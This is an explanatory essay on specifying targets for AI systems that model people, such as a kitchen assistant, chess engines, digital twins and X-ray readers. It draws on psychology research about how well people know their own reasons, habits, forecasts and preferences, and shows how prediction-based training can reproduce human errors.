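# Do people understand their own behaviour well enough to tell an AI that models them what to optimise?

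## What it means to specify a target for a system that models people

Many AI systems use records of human behaviour to model people, meaning that they contain some account, usually a statistical one, of what people do. A video site ranks clips by what its visitors watched before, a chess program plays the moves that club players tend to play, and a language model fills in a survey in place of one particular customer. Each system also has a target, which is whatever its builders set it up to optimise. The video site's target might be minutes watched. Its builders may hope for something else, such as visitors being glad afterwards that they visited, but that won't affect the ranking unless somebody finds a way to write it into the target.

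Rain forecasters can measure rain, which is also what they want to know about. Designers of systems that model people can measure behaviour, but they often care about something behind it, such as what a person likes, knows, or would choose on a better day. Asking people also gives imperfect evidence, because they misremember what they did, regret what they chose, and choose differently from one day to the next. How much this matters depends on the system's job, because only some systems need people to understand themselves in order to have a sensible target.

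### A kitchen assistant

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart pantry" that observes what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. It keeps milk in stock and supplies samples of unfamiliar foods, which the owner enjoys. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and until now has limited the habit by buying only small bags. The pantry starts ordering large bags, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. This happens even though the manufacturer's only goal is a pantry that people enjoy in the long term. The pantry was supposed to learn what its owner preferred, but it learned what its owner would eat. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call this mismatch an inversion problem.

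*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives an earlier version of this example, in which a party guest nearly empties a bowl of crisps before noticing. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl, and still be hoping so while the host refills it. A bowl of salad would raise no such doubt, so the host would also be wrong to treat all eating as poor evidence of what a guest wants.

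A hypothetical example with invented figures combines the two stories. A kitchen assistant does the shopping for one owner, who picks crisps over salad on 80% of evenings but picks salad 73% of the time when ordering a week ahead. What should the assistant stock?

### Predicting, emulating and serving

The target depends on what the assistant is for, and people easily confuse three possible jobs. The assistant could predict what its owner will do. It could emulate the owner, acting as the owner would, mistakes included. Or it could serve the owner by working out what the owner wants and helping to bring it about.

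A supermarket deciding how many bags of crisps to deliver to the neighbourhood needs only prediction. Its designers would train the system on a prediction objective. For each evening on record, the system gives a probability to each option, and it scores higher when it gave a high probability to what the owner picked. The designers need plenty of records but almost no theory of the owner's mind. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe a "machine-learning culture" that works this way, largely without psychology. Designers still need some knowledge of people to decide what to record. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, yet they know of no system for automating medical judgement that takes fatigue into account. Adding the radiologist's hours would presumably improve a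 forecast of what the radiologist will say, but the forecast still wouldn't be the radiologist's best judgement, which is what the hospital wanted.

Chess shows how much changing a system's target can change the system, because the rest of the game stays the same. Ordinary chess engines are built to win. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to predict the next move that a human of a given rating would play. Averaged over three skill bands, it matched the human's move 53% of the time, compared with 38% to 45% for different versions of Stockfish and Leela, two engines built to win. Top engines can beat any human, but this evidently doesn't make them good at predicting human moves.

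A predictor can emulate a person by acting out its own forecasts, but prediction and emulation have to be scored differently. If someone usually has crisps in the evening but sometimes has salad, a predictor that guessed "crisps" every time would be right most evenings, but an assistant that chose crisps every time would be a poor copy of that person. A good copy has to reproduce the whole pattern of choices, including the rarer ones, which a count of correct guesses can miss.

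Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, ran into this gap when they tried to reproduce the styles of 16 famous players, including Fischer and Kasparov. They tuned Maia-2 to each player's games and then added a search procedure that looks some moves ahead. The search reduced the share of moves that matched the player's own from 45.5% to 26.3%. It also reduced the average divergence between the system's overall spread of moves and the player's from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means that the two spreads are identical. The search therefore made the system much worse at predicting individual moves but apparently better at reproducing the player's overall style. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn, however, that the search and their compression of the data may simply have smoothed the differences away. Even 0.101 isn't very close, since it equals the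 smallest divergence they found between the games of two different players, and two samples of one player's games never differed by more than 0.069.

A more commercial form of emulation is the digital twin, a language model that receives one person's past answers and responds as that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes its task as answering new questions as the person would. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), existing benchmarks mainly check how well twins predict answers that the researchers held back, often compared with how consistently the person answers the same questions a second time. These benchmarks measure prediction rather than emulation, so a twin can score well without resembling the person. For example, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models achieved low average error on personality questionnaires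 while, in many configurations, staying close to what one would guess about people in general.

The designer of an emulator therefore has to know whom to copy, in which situations, and what counts as a resemblance. The designer doesn't have to decide which actions are mistakes, because an emulator is meant to copy those too. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked the moves of Maia, the forerunner of Maia-2, for biases that chess writers had documented in humans, and found that Maia reproduced most of them, including a preference for captures and checks over quieter moves.

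Serving a person differs from the other targets. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches somebody in the morning and learns that the person wants coffee. The robot should use what it learned to pursue one fixed aim, doing well by the person. It should not start wanting coffee itself, whereas a robot that emulated the person would pour the coffee for itself.

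Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from inverse reinforcement learning, an approach to goal inference that works out what a person is trying to achieve from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list the usual reasons for inferring goals instead of copying behaviour: a system may have to do better than people do, cope with surroundings in which nobody has shown it what to do, or be open to inspection. A system that copied the kitchen's owner exactly would also copy the owner's mistakes, forgetting the milk just as often.

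A system that predicts a person can be scored against that person's next choice, and one that emulates a person can be scored against their record. A system that serves a person succeeds when the person gets what they want, which the data doesn't record. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the problem up as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the game to a kitchen, where a person and a robot prepare a meal together and the robot has to work out the right recipe. The robot tries to infer what people want but can't fully spell out. The game therefore allows for a person who is bad at explaining what they want, but not for one who doesn't know, because it assumes the human fully knows the reward from the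 start.

### Wants, actions and what lies between them

A designer who wants a system to serve people based on their behaviour needs some view of how people's wants lead to their actions. The field has a few terms for describing this.

A policy describes what a person would do in every situation. A commuter's policy might include taking the 8.10 train on weekdays, the bus if the trains are on strike, and a taxi when late for something important. A policy doesn't include the person's reasons, so two commuters could follow the same policy for completely different reasons.

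A reward function uses numbers to describe how much a person wants each outcome, though hardly anyone has such numbers in their head. For the commuter, a seat on the train might score 5, standing 2 and arriving late −10.

The planner is the process between the two that turns wants into actions. Two commuters may have exactly the same wants, but one checks the timetable while the other relies on a vague memory of it and misses the train. Armstrong and Mindermann write the relation as *p*(*R*) = *π*, where the planner *p* takes the reward function *R* and produces the policy *π*. All of the person's biases and lapses are part of *p*.

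Nobody can observe a planner directly, so the designer has to make assumptions about it. An error model is an assumption about how a person's actions differ from those that would best serve their wants. Colleagues of the man who misses trains use one whenever they conclude that he meant to be on time. The most common formal error model is the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this rule, people mostly choose well, and they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

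Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that such a rule leaves out systematic errors, such as those of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could forecast this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what the person values. The paper's error model allows for false beliefs and divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how steeply the person discounts the future. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

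Revealed preferences are what a person's choices suggest they want, and stated preferences are what the person says they want. The two can differ even when nobody is lying. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook's feed in the United States, which found that the ranking algorithm, built on past clicks and similar behaviour, placed posts by White users' Black friends systematically lower. In a survey, users seemed to value posts by friends of either race equally. In the kitchen records, the evening crisps and the salad order are both revealed preferences, because ordering is also a choice. The owner's revealed preferences therefore conflict with each other even before anyone asks what the owner wants.

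Some designers will say that the order placed in a cool moment is the one to trust. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan take roughly that view. They split a person into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, and treat the wants of the forward-looking self as the person's "actual" preferences. They present this as a perspective they adopt, not as a finding from the data. *The Inversion Problem* likewise defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, though it concedes in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". The convention is sensible for crisps, but a designer who relies on it has added a judgement to the record of choices, and the owner might not agree with it.

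### Two kinds of self-knowledge

Whether people understand themselves well enough to tell a system what to optimise depends on whether they know how they behave and which parts of that behaviour they would want kept.

Evans and colleagues use two characters, Alice and Beth, to show the difference between knowing what you want and predicting what you will do. At the start of a walk, both would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route, which leads past a doughnut shop, and goes in when she gets close. Beth foresees that she would do the same and takes a longer route to avoid it. At the outset, Alice could say which meal she would want a helper to steer her towards, but she would be wrong about where she will eat. Evans and colleagues showed such routes to 120 people, who had already seen the walker head for the café on two earlier trips. Participants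 gave the highest ratings to explanations that the walker had given in to temptation or avoided it. Onlookers can therefore easily distinguish what someone wants from what they do, at least when the setting is familiar and they know something of the person's past choices.

The reverse case is just as common. A man may know that he will open the crisps tonight but have no settled view on whether he'd like the habit gone. It may be the one pleasure of a dull evening, or just a rut. His accurate forecast doesn't help an assistant decide whether to protect the habit or work around it. A smoker who expects to smoke tomorrow and wishes he wouldn't knows both what he is likely to do and what he wants, which makes it easier to build an assistant for him.

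Prediction requires neither kind of self-knowledge from the person, because the records can replace it. The same is true of emulation if the records cover enough situations. Serving requires somebody to choose which behaviour to keep, and if the owner can't, the designer will, knowingly or not. It can also require the other kind of self-knowledge. The kitchen's owner might be Alice, who orders salad because she expects to eat it, or Beth, who knows what she does in the evenings and orders salad to keep crisps out of the house. Both would fill in the same order form. If the assistant adds a bag of crisps as a treat, it spoils Beth's plan, but if it leaves them out, Alice will look for crisps on Thursday night and not understand why there are none.

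## How well people know their own behaviour and reasons

An assistant that can't tell whether it works for Alice or for Beth could ask its owner. She could explain why she ordered the salad, say how often she eats crisps, predict what she will eat on Thursday, or state which food she prefers. Psychologists have tested people on all four kinds of question, and people do much better on some than on others.

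### Why I chose it

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passing shoppers which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly all of them said no.

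Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain a choice roughly as a stranger would, by asking what usually causes such a choice. This gives the right answer when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but a wrong one when the cause is something nobody would think of, such as an item's position in a row, or when a plausible cause had no effect.

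They demonstrated the second mistake with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some of the 152 students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. When the researchers later showed the description to students who hadn't read it, those students predicted a very similar effect, so having read the full passage evidently gave students no advantage over guessing.

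These were small studies, and Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit, though, that their own guesses about what would sway people were no better than the participants'. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that an influence people don't notice can work alongside the reason they give. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Both reasons may well have been true, and may even have contributed to the answer, since "ocean" was unlikely to make students think of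 Tide if they had never heard of it.

Results like these compare groups, so they can't show that any particular person gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Even counting those who said later that they had noticed something, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but making the two faces less alike didn't help.

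Most participants then explained the choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some were demonstrably false, as when a person who had picked a blonde praised the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others still described the original face, for instance by mentioning a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so some people had kept traces of their real reason without noticing that it no longer fitted. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

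According to The Psychologist, Johansson says interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that, in later experiments, many people still missed the swap when researchers took attention, engagement and social pressure into account. A more serious doubt is that participants may not have cared much which of two strangers was prettier. Someone with only a slight preference had little reason to defend it and might have been happy enough with either photograph.

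The way the experimenter asks also matters. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, but had an expert interviewer guide people through describing some of their choices. With this help, participants detected the swap 80% of the time. They could apparently recall what had gone on in their heads, but seldom did so unprompted. An interview might also make people pay more attention to the photograph, which would improve detection without showing much about introspection.

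In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a rule in reply to this kind of scepticism. They argued that people can report what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud while doing a task, but become unreliable when they are asked late or asked about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer the answer. A shopper who paid no attention to where the stockings lay had nothing to report about position. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for much of this. They wrote that their studies didn't show that people could never be accurate, and that testing this would mean interrupting the process as it happened, alerting people to watch it, or coaching them in how to introspect.

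The most direct recent challenge to their view is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main task, participants made 100 choices between two options, such as two homes to rent, that differed on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they thought they had given each attribute. The researchers compared each participant's reported weights with the weights that made a mathematical model of choice best fit that participant's choices.

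The reported and fitted weights matched closely. Their average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It fell to 0.57 in a third study, in which participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one of their picks. The correlations for homes were high partly because about half of the participants had used only one attribute and just had to say which. But leaving out people who used only one attribute lowered the average correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and to 0.52 for films.

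People might have managed this without introspection, by drawing conclusions from watching their own choices. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing all of a participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. If Nisbett and Wilson were right that people explain themselves much as a stranger would, the observers should have done about as well as the participants. They did worse, which suggests that the participants knew something about their choices that the observers couldn't infer from the choices alone.

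Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Some people add up all the pros and cons, while others use shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute. Participants' reports of using shortcuts were only weakly related to the fitted models' estimates, with standardised coefficients of 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for reports of how much weight they gave each attribute. Morris and colleagues argue that research from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's self-knowledge because it assumed that everyone adds up the pros and cons, which only 40% of their participants did.

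The findings of the stockings and homes studies are compatible because the two studies asked about different things. People choosing a home saw a list of nine attributes and then answered questions about the same nine. They weren't asked whether they favoured the option on the right, so they could describe accurately how much they cared about kitchens and still fail to notice an influence that wasn't on the list. For a designer, this is encouraging about the features that people consciously compare, but it doesn't help with the influence of a screen layout.

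Free-text explanations are harder to score, because somebody has to decide which reasons each one contains. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff, 2026) used a language model to do this. The researchers asked 86 people to choose between two lotteries in each of 20 problems, with real money at stake, and to write a few lines about how and why they had chosen. The model checked each explanation for 47 possible reasons, such as avoiding a loss or preferring the lottery whose most likely outcome was better. Each reason also had a formal version that picked out one lottery. When the researchers predicted that a person would choose the lottery favoured by most of the reasons in their explanation, the prediction was right 95% of the time.

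The figure is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because participants wrote their explanations after choosing, and anyone inventing a reason afterwards would naturally invent one that favoured the lottery they had taken. The person who praised the dark hair in the wrong photograph also gave a reason that fitted that photograph. A match therefore shows that the explanation was coherent, but not that the reason caused the choice. Better evidence is that a model built from the identified reasons predicted new choices about as well as prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice. Fuławka and colleagues also found that the reasons varied more with the structure of the problem than from person to person. If this holds outside lotteries, an assistant that learned why its owner chose one meal couldn't assume that the same reason would apply to the next.

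In TU Dresden's announcement, *New TUD study* (2026), Fuławka suggests that such explanations may be especially valuable for complicated decisions about money, medicine or policy. That may be right, because people make such decisions too rarely for anyone to infer their reasons from choices alone. But the experiment only involved lotteries whose odds and prizes were all shown on screen, and far more factors might influence a patient's choice of treatment without the patient noticing.

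### How often I do it

People find it rather hard to count how often they have done something, although this should be easier than explaining why, because the behaviour was observable and they were there each time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that compared people's self-reported use of phones, social media and other digital media with logged use. Across 66 comparisons involving 52,007 people, the correlation between the two was 0.38. Squaring this gives about 0.14, so differences in what people reported accounted for roughly 14% of the differences in logged use.

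Group averages were also inaccurate. In 49 comparisons of a group's average estimate with its logged average, only three estimates came within 5%. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 were too low, so a designer can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed percentage from everyone's answer. The typical individual was presumably further off than the group, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average.

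One unusual study in the collection shows that people can be very wrong about amounts and still know something useful. Its 45 participants reported an average of 73 minutes of use, about 18 times the 4 minutes logged. Yet their estimates correlated with the logs at 0.87, the highest figure in the review, because the heavier users knew that they were heavier users. Parry and colleagues treat this study as an outlier, and removing it barely changes the overall result, so it would be unwise to expect people to rank themselves this well in general.

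Parry and colleagues suggest that such questions are difficult because people find it hardest to recall things they do often and in the middle of other things, such as glancing at a phone during dinner. Their answers then reflect what they believe about their habits, so someone who thinks they are hardly ever online will report spending little time there. Evening snacking is also frequent and done alongside other things, although Parry and colleagues studied only digital media. People may well be better at recalling rare events, such as buying a car.

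Logs have faults too. Some count an app as in use when it is only running in the background, and others miss activity on a second device. The kitchen assistant's log records how many bags of crisps it ordered but not whether the owner ate them, gave them to guests or threw them away. Parry and colleagues still think that logs should be more reliable than self-reports, which seems reasonable for questions about minutes of use or bags ordered.

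The review also covers questionnaires about problematic use, which ask people whether they have an unhealthy relationship with their phone. Scores on these correlated with logged use at only 0.25. Parry and colleagues say that the questionnaires measure something distinct from use, so the weak correlation isn't simply evidence that people misjudge how much they use their phones. Someone may be content with four hours a day on their phone, while someone else resents most of the 40 minutes they spend on it. A designer who wants to know whether a habit bothers someone shouldn't discard the person's answer because it disagrees with the log.

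### What I will do

Asking people about their future behaviour adds a source of error, because they have to predict their circumstances as well as themselves. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, started from the observation that people typically think they are kinder and more generous than their peers. Most people can't be above the median, so some of them must be wrong. They may overrate themselves, or they may judge themselves accurately and be too cynical about everyone else.

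To find out which, the researchers asked students to predict what they and other students would do, then compared the predictions with what happened. One study asked about buying a daffodil in a charity drive for the American Cancer Society. *science behind holier than thou*, a blog post by Sanidopoulos (2010), says that about 250 students were asked, about a month before the sale. In another study, students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. A third was about voting in a presidential election, and fellow students predicted each voter's behaviour after reading a little about that person's interest in the election. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the results.

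| Act | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | Actually did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The students predicted one another's behaviour much more accurately than their own. Almost twice as many expected to buy a daffodil as bought one, while their predictions about others were only a little too generous.

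These figures show how often a group acted, but people's forecasts about themselves may still help predict which of them will act. Even if too many students say they will vote, those who say so should be more likely to vote than those who say they won't. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.51, while forecasts by strangers who had just five pieces of information about the person correlated at 0.48. Self-forecasts therefore contain real information, but a stranger could have worked out most of it from a few facts. When the act matters, people who know the forecaster well can even predict it better than the forecaster. Dunning cites research in which roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last more accurately than the student did.

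His explanation is that people give too much weight to their own intentions. They know that tiredness, temptation and other people's opinions affect what others do, but expect to carry out their own plans regardless. In one experiment, students were asked whether they would help if a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected the presence of a group to reduce other people's helping from 72% to 50%. When the spill was staged for real, helping fell from 50% to 23%. The students had overestimated how helpful everyone is. They were roughly right about how much a group reduces helping, but didn't expect it to affect them.

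The same habit makes people turn down help that would work. In another study that Dunning describes, participants considered a service that would monitor their spending and send them tips on saving. They thought it would make almost no difference to whether they kept to their own budgets, because they believed that depended on how firmly they intended to save. They estimated that other people would be 17% more likely to succeed with it. People randomly assigned to the service were about 11% more likely to succeed. Beth, who takes the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop, is unusual in applying to herself what she knows about other people.

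However, most of these studies concern admirable acts, where people have an obvious motive to flatter themselves. A smoker who expects to smoke tomorrow has no such motive and is probably right. Ordering salad for next week is more like predicting that you will buy the daffodil, since both are flattering. The size of the error also varies with upbringing. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted a week earlier, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' behaviour accurately.

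Dunning recommends asking what other people would do in the same situation, or letting someone who knows a little about you make the forecast. A model trained on other people's records does something similar. An assistant predicting what its owner will eat on Thursday should weigh her intention along with what she and people like her ate on previous Thursdays.

### What I prefer

People's stated preferences can mislead designers, just as their reasons, counts and forecasts can, even though knowing what you like seems to require no memory or theory of the mind. An experiment with bets showed that people's answers can depend on the form of the question, even when the options stay the same.

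Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a smaller chance of a big one. A pair of the kind they used looks like this:

- The safer bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
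- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safer bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 on average, and the long shot is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. These averages are so close that a person could reasonably choose either bet.

When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people which of two bets they would rather play, many picked the safer one. When asked to price each bet separately, many who had picked the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but says it is worth $3.80 to her and the long shot $6. If she stands by all her answers, a trader can take advantage of her. She pays the trader $6 for the long shot, swaps it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and sells the safer bet back for $3.80. She has lost $2.20 and owns neither bet, and her answers imply that she should accept the same trades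 again.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people focus on different things when they answer the two questions. A person choosing between the bets focuses on the near certainty of winning one of them. A person setting a price has to answer in dollars, so she starts from the $16 prize and adjusts downwards for the risk, but not by enough. Economists suspected that the experiments were careless or that participants had no reason to think hard. David Grether and Charles Plott tested these suspicions in 1979 with real payments and tighter procedures, and the reversals persisted.

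Slovic and others went on to argue that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for one. On this view, a person works out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling a preference she already had. A different question can therefore produce a different answer without either being a misreport.

An economics lecture by Schilbach (2020), *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, covers Nisbett and Wilson's work and an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003). The experimenters asked students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered more, even though the digits had nothing to do with the goods. But the same students offered more for the better of two bottles of wine, so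 the amounts were arbitrary but their order made sense, a pattern Ariely and his colleagues called coherent arbitrariness.

The words "inaccessible" and "malleable" in the lecture's title describe different problems for a designer. If people have a preference but can't access it, better questions or more observations might uncover it. But if the question partly shapes the preference, collecting more answers to the same question will only measure that influence more precisely. Asking in several ways would at least show whether the answers disagree, though not which one to use.

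The idea of constructed preferences has limits. The bets above differ in average value by one cent. If the long shot paid $1,600, hardly anyone would choose the safer bet, whatever the wording. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, participants choosing homes were also consistent enough over 100 choices for a model to extract their weights, and they then described those weights quite well. People who form a preference on the spot may still base it on stable tastes, such as a dislike of noise or a love of salt. How much an answer shifts with the question probably depends on how familiar the options are and how close they are in value.

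### Which parts of a target people can supply

A designer building a system to serve someone has to work out that person's policy, planner and reward function, and needs the person's help with some of these more than others. Records of her behaviour are generally a better guide to her policy than her memory, and other people's behaviour is a useful check on her plans. Her own account is most useful for situations that haven't come up before, but in those she is also likely to predict that she will behave better than she actually would.

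She can describe only parts of the planner. She may know that she gives in to crisps when she is tired, but if she tends to pick whatever the assistant lists last, she probably doesn't know it. An experimenter can test for this by reordering the list and seeing whether her choices change, which is how Nisbett and Wilson detected some of the influences that their participants denied.

She can help much more with the reward function. She can say which features of a meal matter to her and roughly how much, if the assistant names the features and asks soon after she has been choosing. She can usually rank clearly different options, but she is less reliable about exact amounts. If the assistant asks her to put a dollar value on a week of healthier dinners, her answer may differ from the value implied by her choice between two weekly menus.

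She is also the best available source on how things feel to her. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposes that people know their inner states, such as anxiety or self-esteem, better than others do, while others who know them well are better judges of outward behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. A friend might well predict the owner's snacking better than she does, but would have to ask her whether she enjoyed it. Dunning, though he doubts self-forecasts, also allows that people have privileged insight into their own doubts and hesitations.

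None of these experiments tested whether people can say which of their own choices were mistakes. Morris and colleagues compared the weights people reported with the weights they had actually used, so a participant who had let one attractive feature dominate the decision would score well by admitting it. Likewise, the kitchen's owner may correctly report that salt and crunch determined what she ate last night. Her report doesn't show whether she would like them to, and the assistant has no log of that either.

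## What a system learns when it is scored on predicting or copying people

The kitchen's records don't mark any evening as a mistake. A designer can still train the assistant on these records by scoring how well it predicts what the owner picks. Nobody has to say which picks she would want to keep, because every pick counts as a correct answer.

### How the score works

For each evening in the log, the system receives whatever the designer has recorded, such as the time and the contents of the cupboard, and gives each option a probability. Suppose it gives crisps 80% and salad 20%. Its loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the option the owner picked. The loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if she picked crisps, and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if she picked salad. Training then adjusts the system's internal numbers slightly, so that it would have given her pick a higher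 probability, and moves on to another evening.

The owner picks crisps on 80% of evenings, so a system that always forecasts an 80% chance of crisps has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50 nats. If its only input is that it is evening, no other forecast does better. A forecast of 50% would have an expected loss of 0.69, and a forecast of 90% would have 0.54. A forecast of 99% would have 0.93, because the loss on salad evenings would be so large. The remaining 0.50 comes from variation in the owner's choices, and more training won't remove it.

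If she ate crisps exactly when she was tired, a system with records of her tiredness could predict every evening correctly, and its loss would fall almost to zero. Those predictions still wouldn't settle what to stock. Her weekly orders, 73% of which are for salad, don't change this. Given data on whether she is ordering ahead or standing at the cupboard, a system can forecast both behaviours as well as possible without resolving the conflict between them, because both forecasts are true.

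Language models learn from text in the same way, but they predict the next fragment of text instead of the snack. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) treats this as one case of a learner imitating a teacher, where the teacher is whatever produced the text.

### Acting on the forecast

A forecast doesn't determine what an assistant does until the designer adds a rule for acting on it. If the assistant chooses dinner by sampling from its forecast, it serves crisps on a random 80% of evenings and salad on the rest. Over a month it reproduces the owner's mix, but it matches what she would have picked on a given evening only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If it always serves the more likely option, it matches her 80% of the time but never serves salad. The training and the loss are the same in both cases, but if the crisps are a habit she would like to lose,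 the second rule makes the habit permanent.

In chess, taking the likeliest option works surprisingly well. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to predict the next move in online games between players rated no higher than 1000. They then varied its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likelier moves. At 1, the model samples moves according to the probabilities it predicts. Near 0, it almost always takes the likeliest move, and it played at a rating of around 1500, far above anyone whose games it had learned from.

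Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, while the other 60% are spread evenly over six different blunders. A model that samples from its forecast will blunder 60% of the time, as the players do, but one that always takes the likeliest move will play the best move, because each blunder gets only 10%. They also prove that if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, sampling can't beat the best player in the data, because a sampled forecast only averages the players. In practice, the gains came from relatively few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

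The vote only helps if people make different mistakes, a condition that *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes as uncorrelated errors. When Zhang and colleagues raised the cap on players' ratings to 1500, the model no longer outplayed its sources. They suspect this was because stronger players' moves vary less, and their measurements of common positions support that explanation. The kitchen's owner is a worse case because she casts all the votes, so no one else's choices can offset her votes for crisps.

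### Learning the radiologist's errors

The kitchen assistant has the same inversion problem as the smart pantry, because its makers have to work back from behaviour to a mental state. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare these makers to a submarine commander, who receives only the times at which echoes return. The commander needs physics to turn those times into distances, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Choices need interpreting too, but people easily mistake a list of choices for a list of preferences.

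The paper's main professional example is a system that reads X-rays. Its makers would like to train it on what was wrong with each patient, but they seldom can. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement. They train it on radiologists' diagnoses instead, and these contain errors from causes other than tiredness. A radiologist may neglect how rare a condition is, or may feel after several negative X-rays in a row that a positive one is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers superimposed a picture of a gorilla on the last X-ray of a set, and a large share of radiologists didn't see it.

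A prediction objective favours learning such errors. Suppose a radiologist overlooks a fracture and writes "clear". On that X-ray, a system that gave "fracture" 99% and "clear" 1% would have a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, while a system that gave "clear" 99% would have a loss of 0.01. If radiologists regularly overlook fractures of this kind, training will push the system towards overlooking them too. Testing it on new X-rays won't reveal the problem if radiologists also supplied the test answers.

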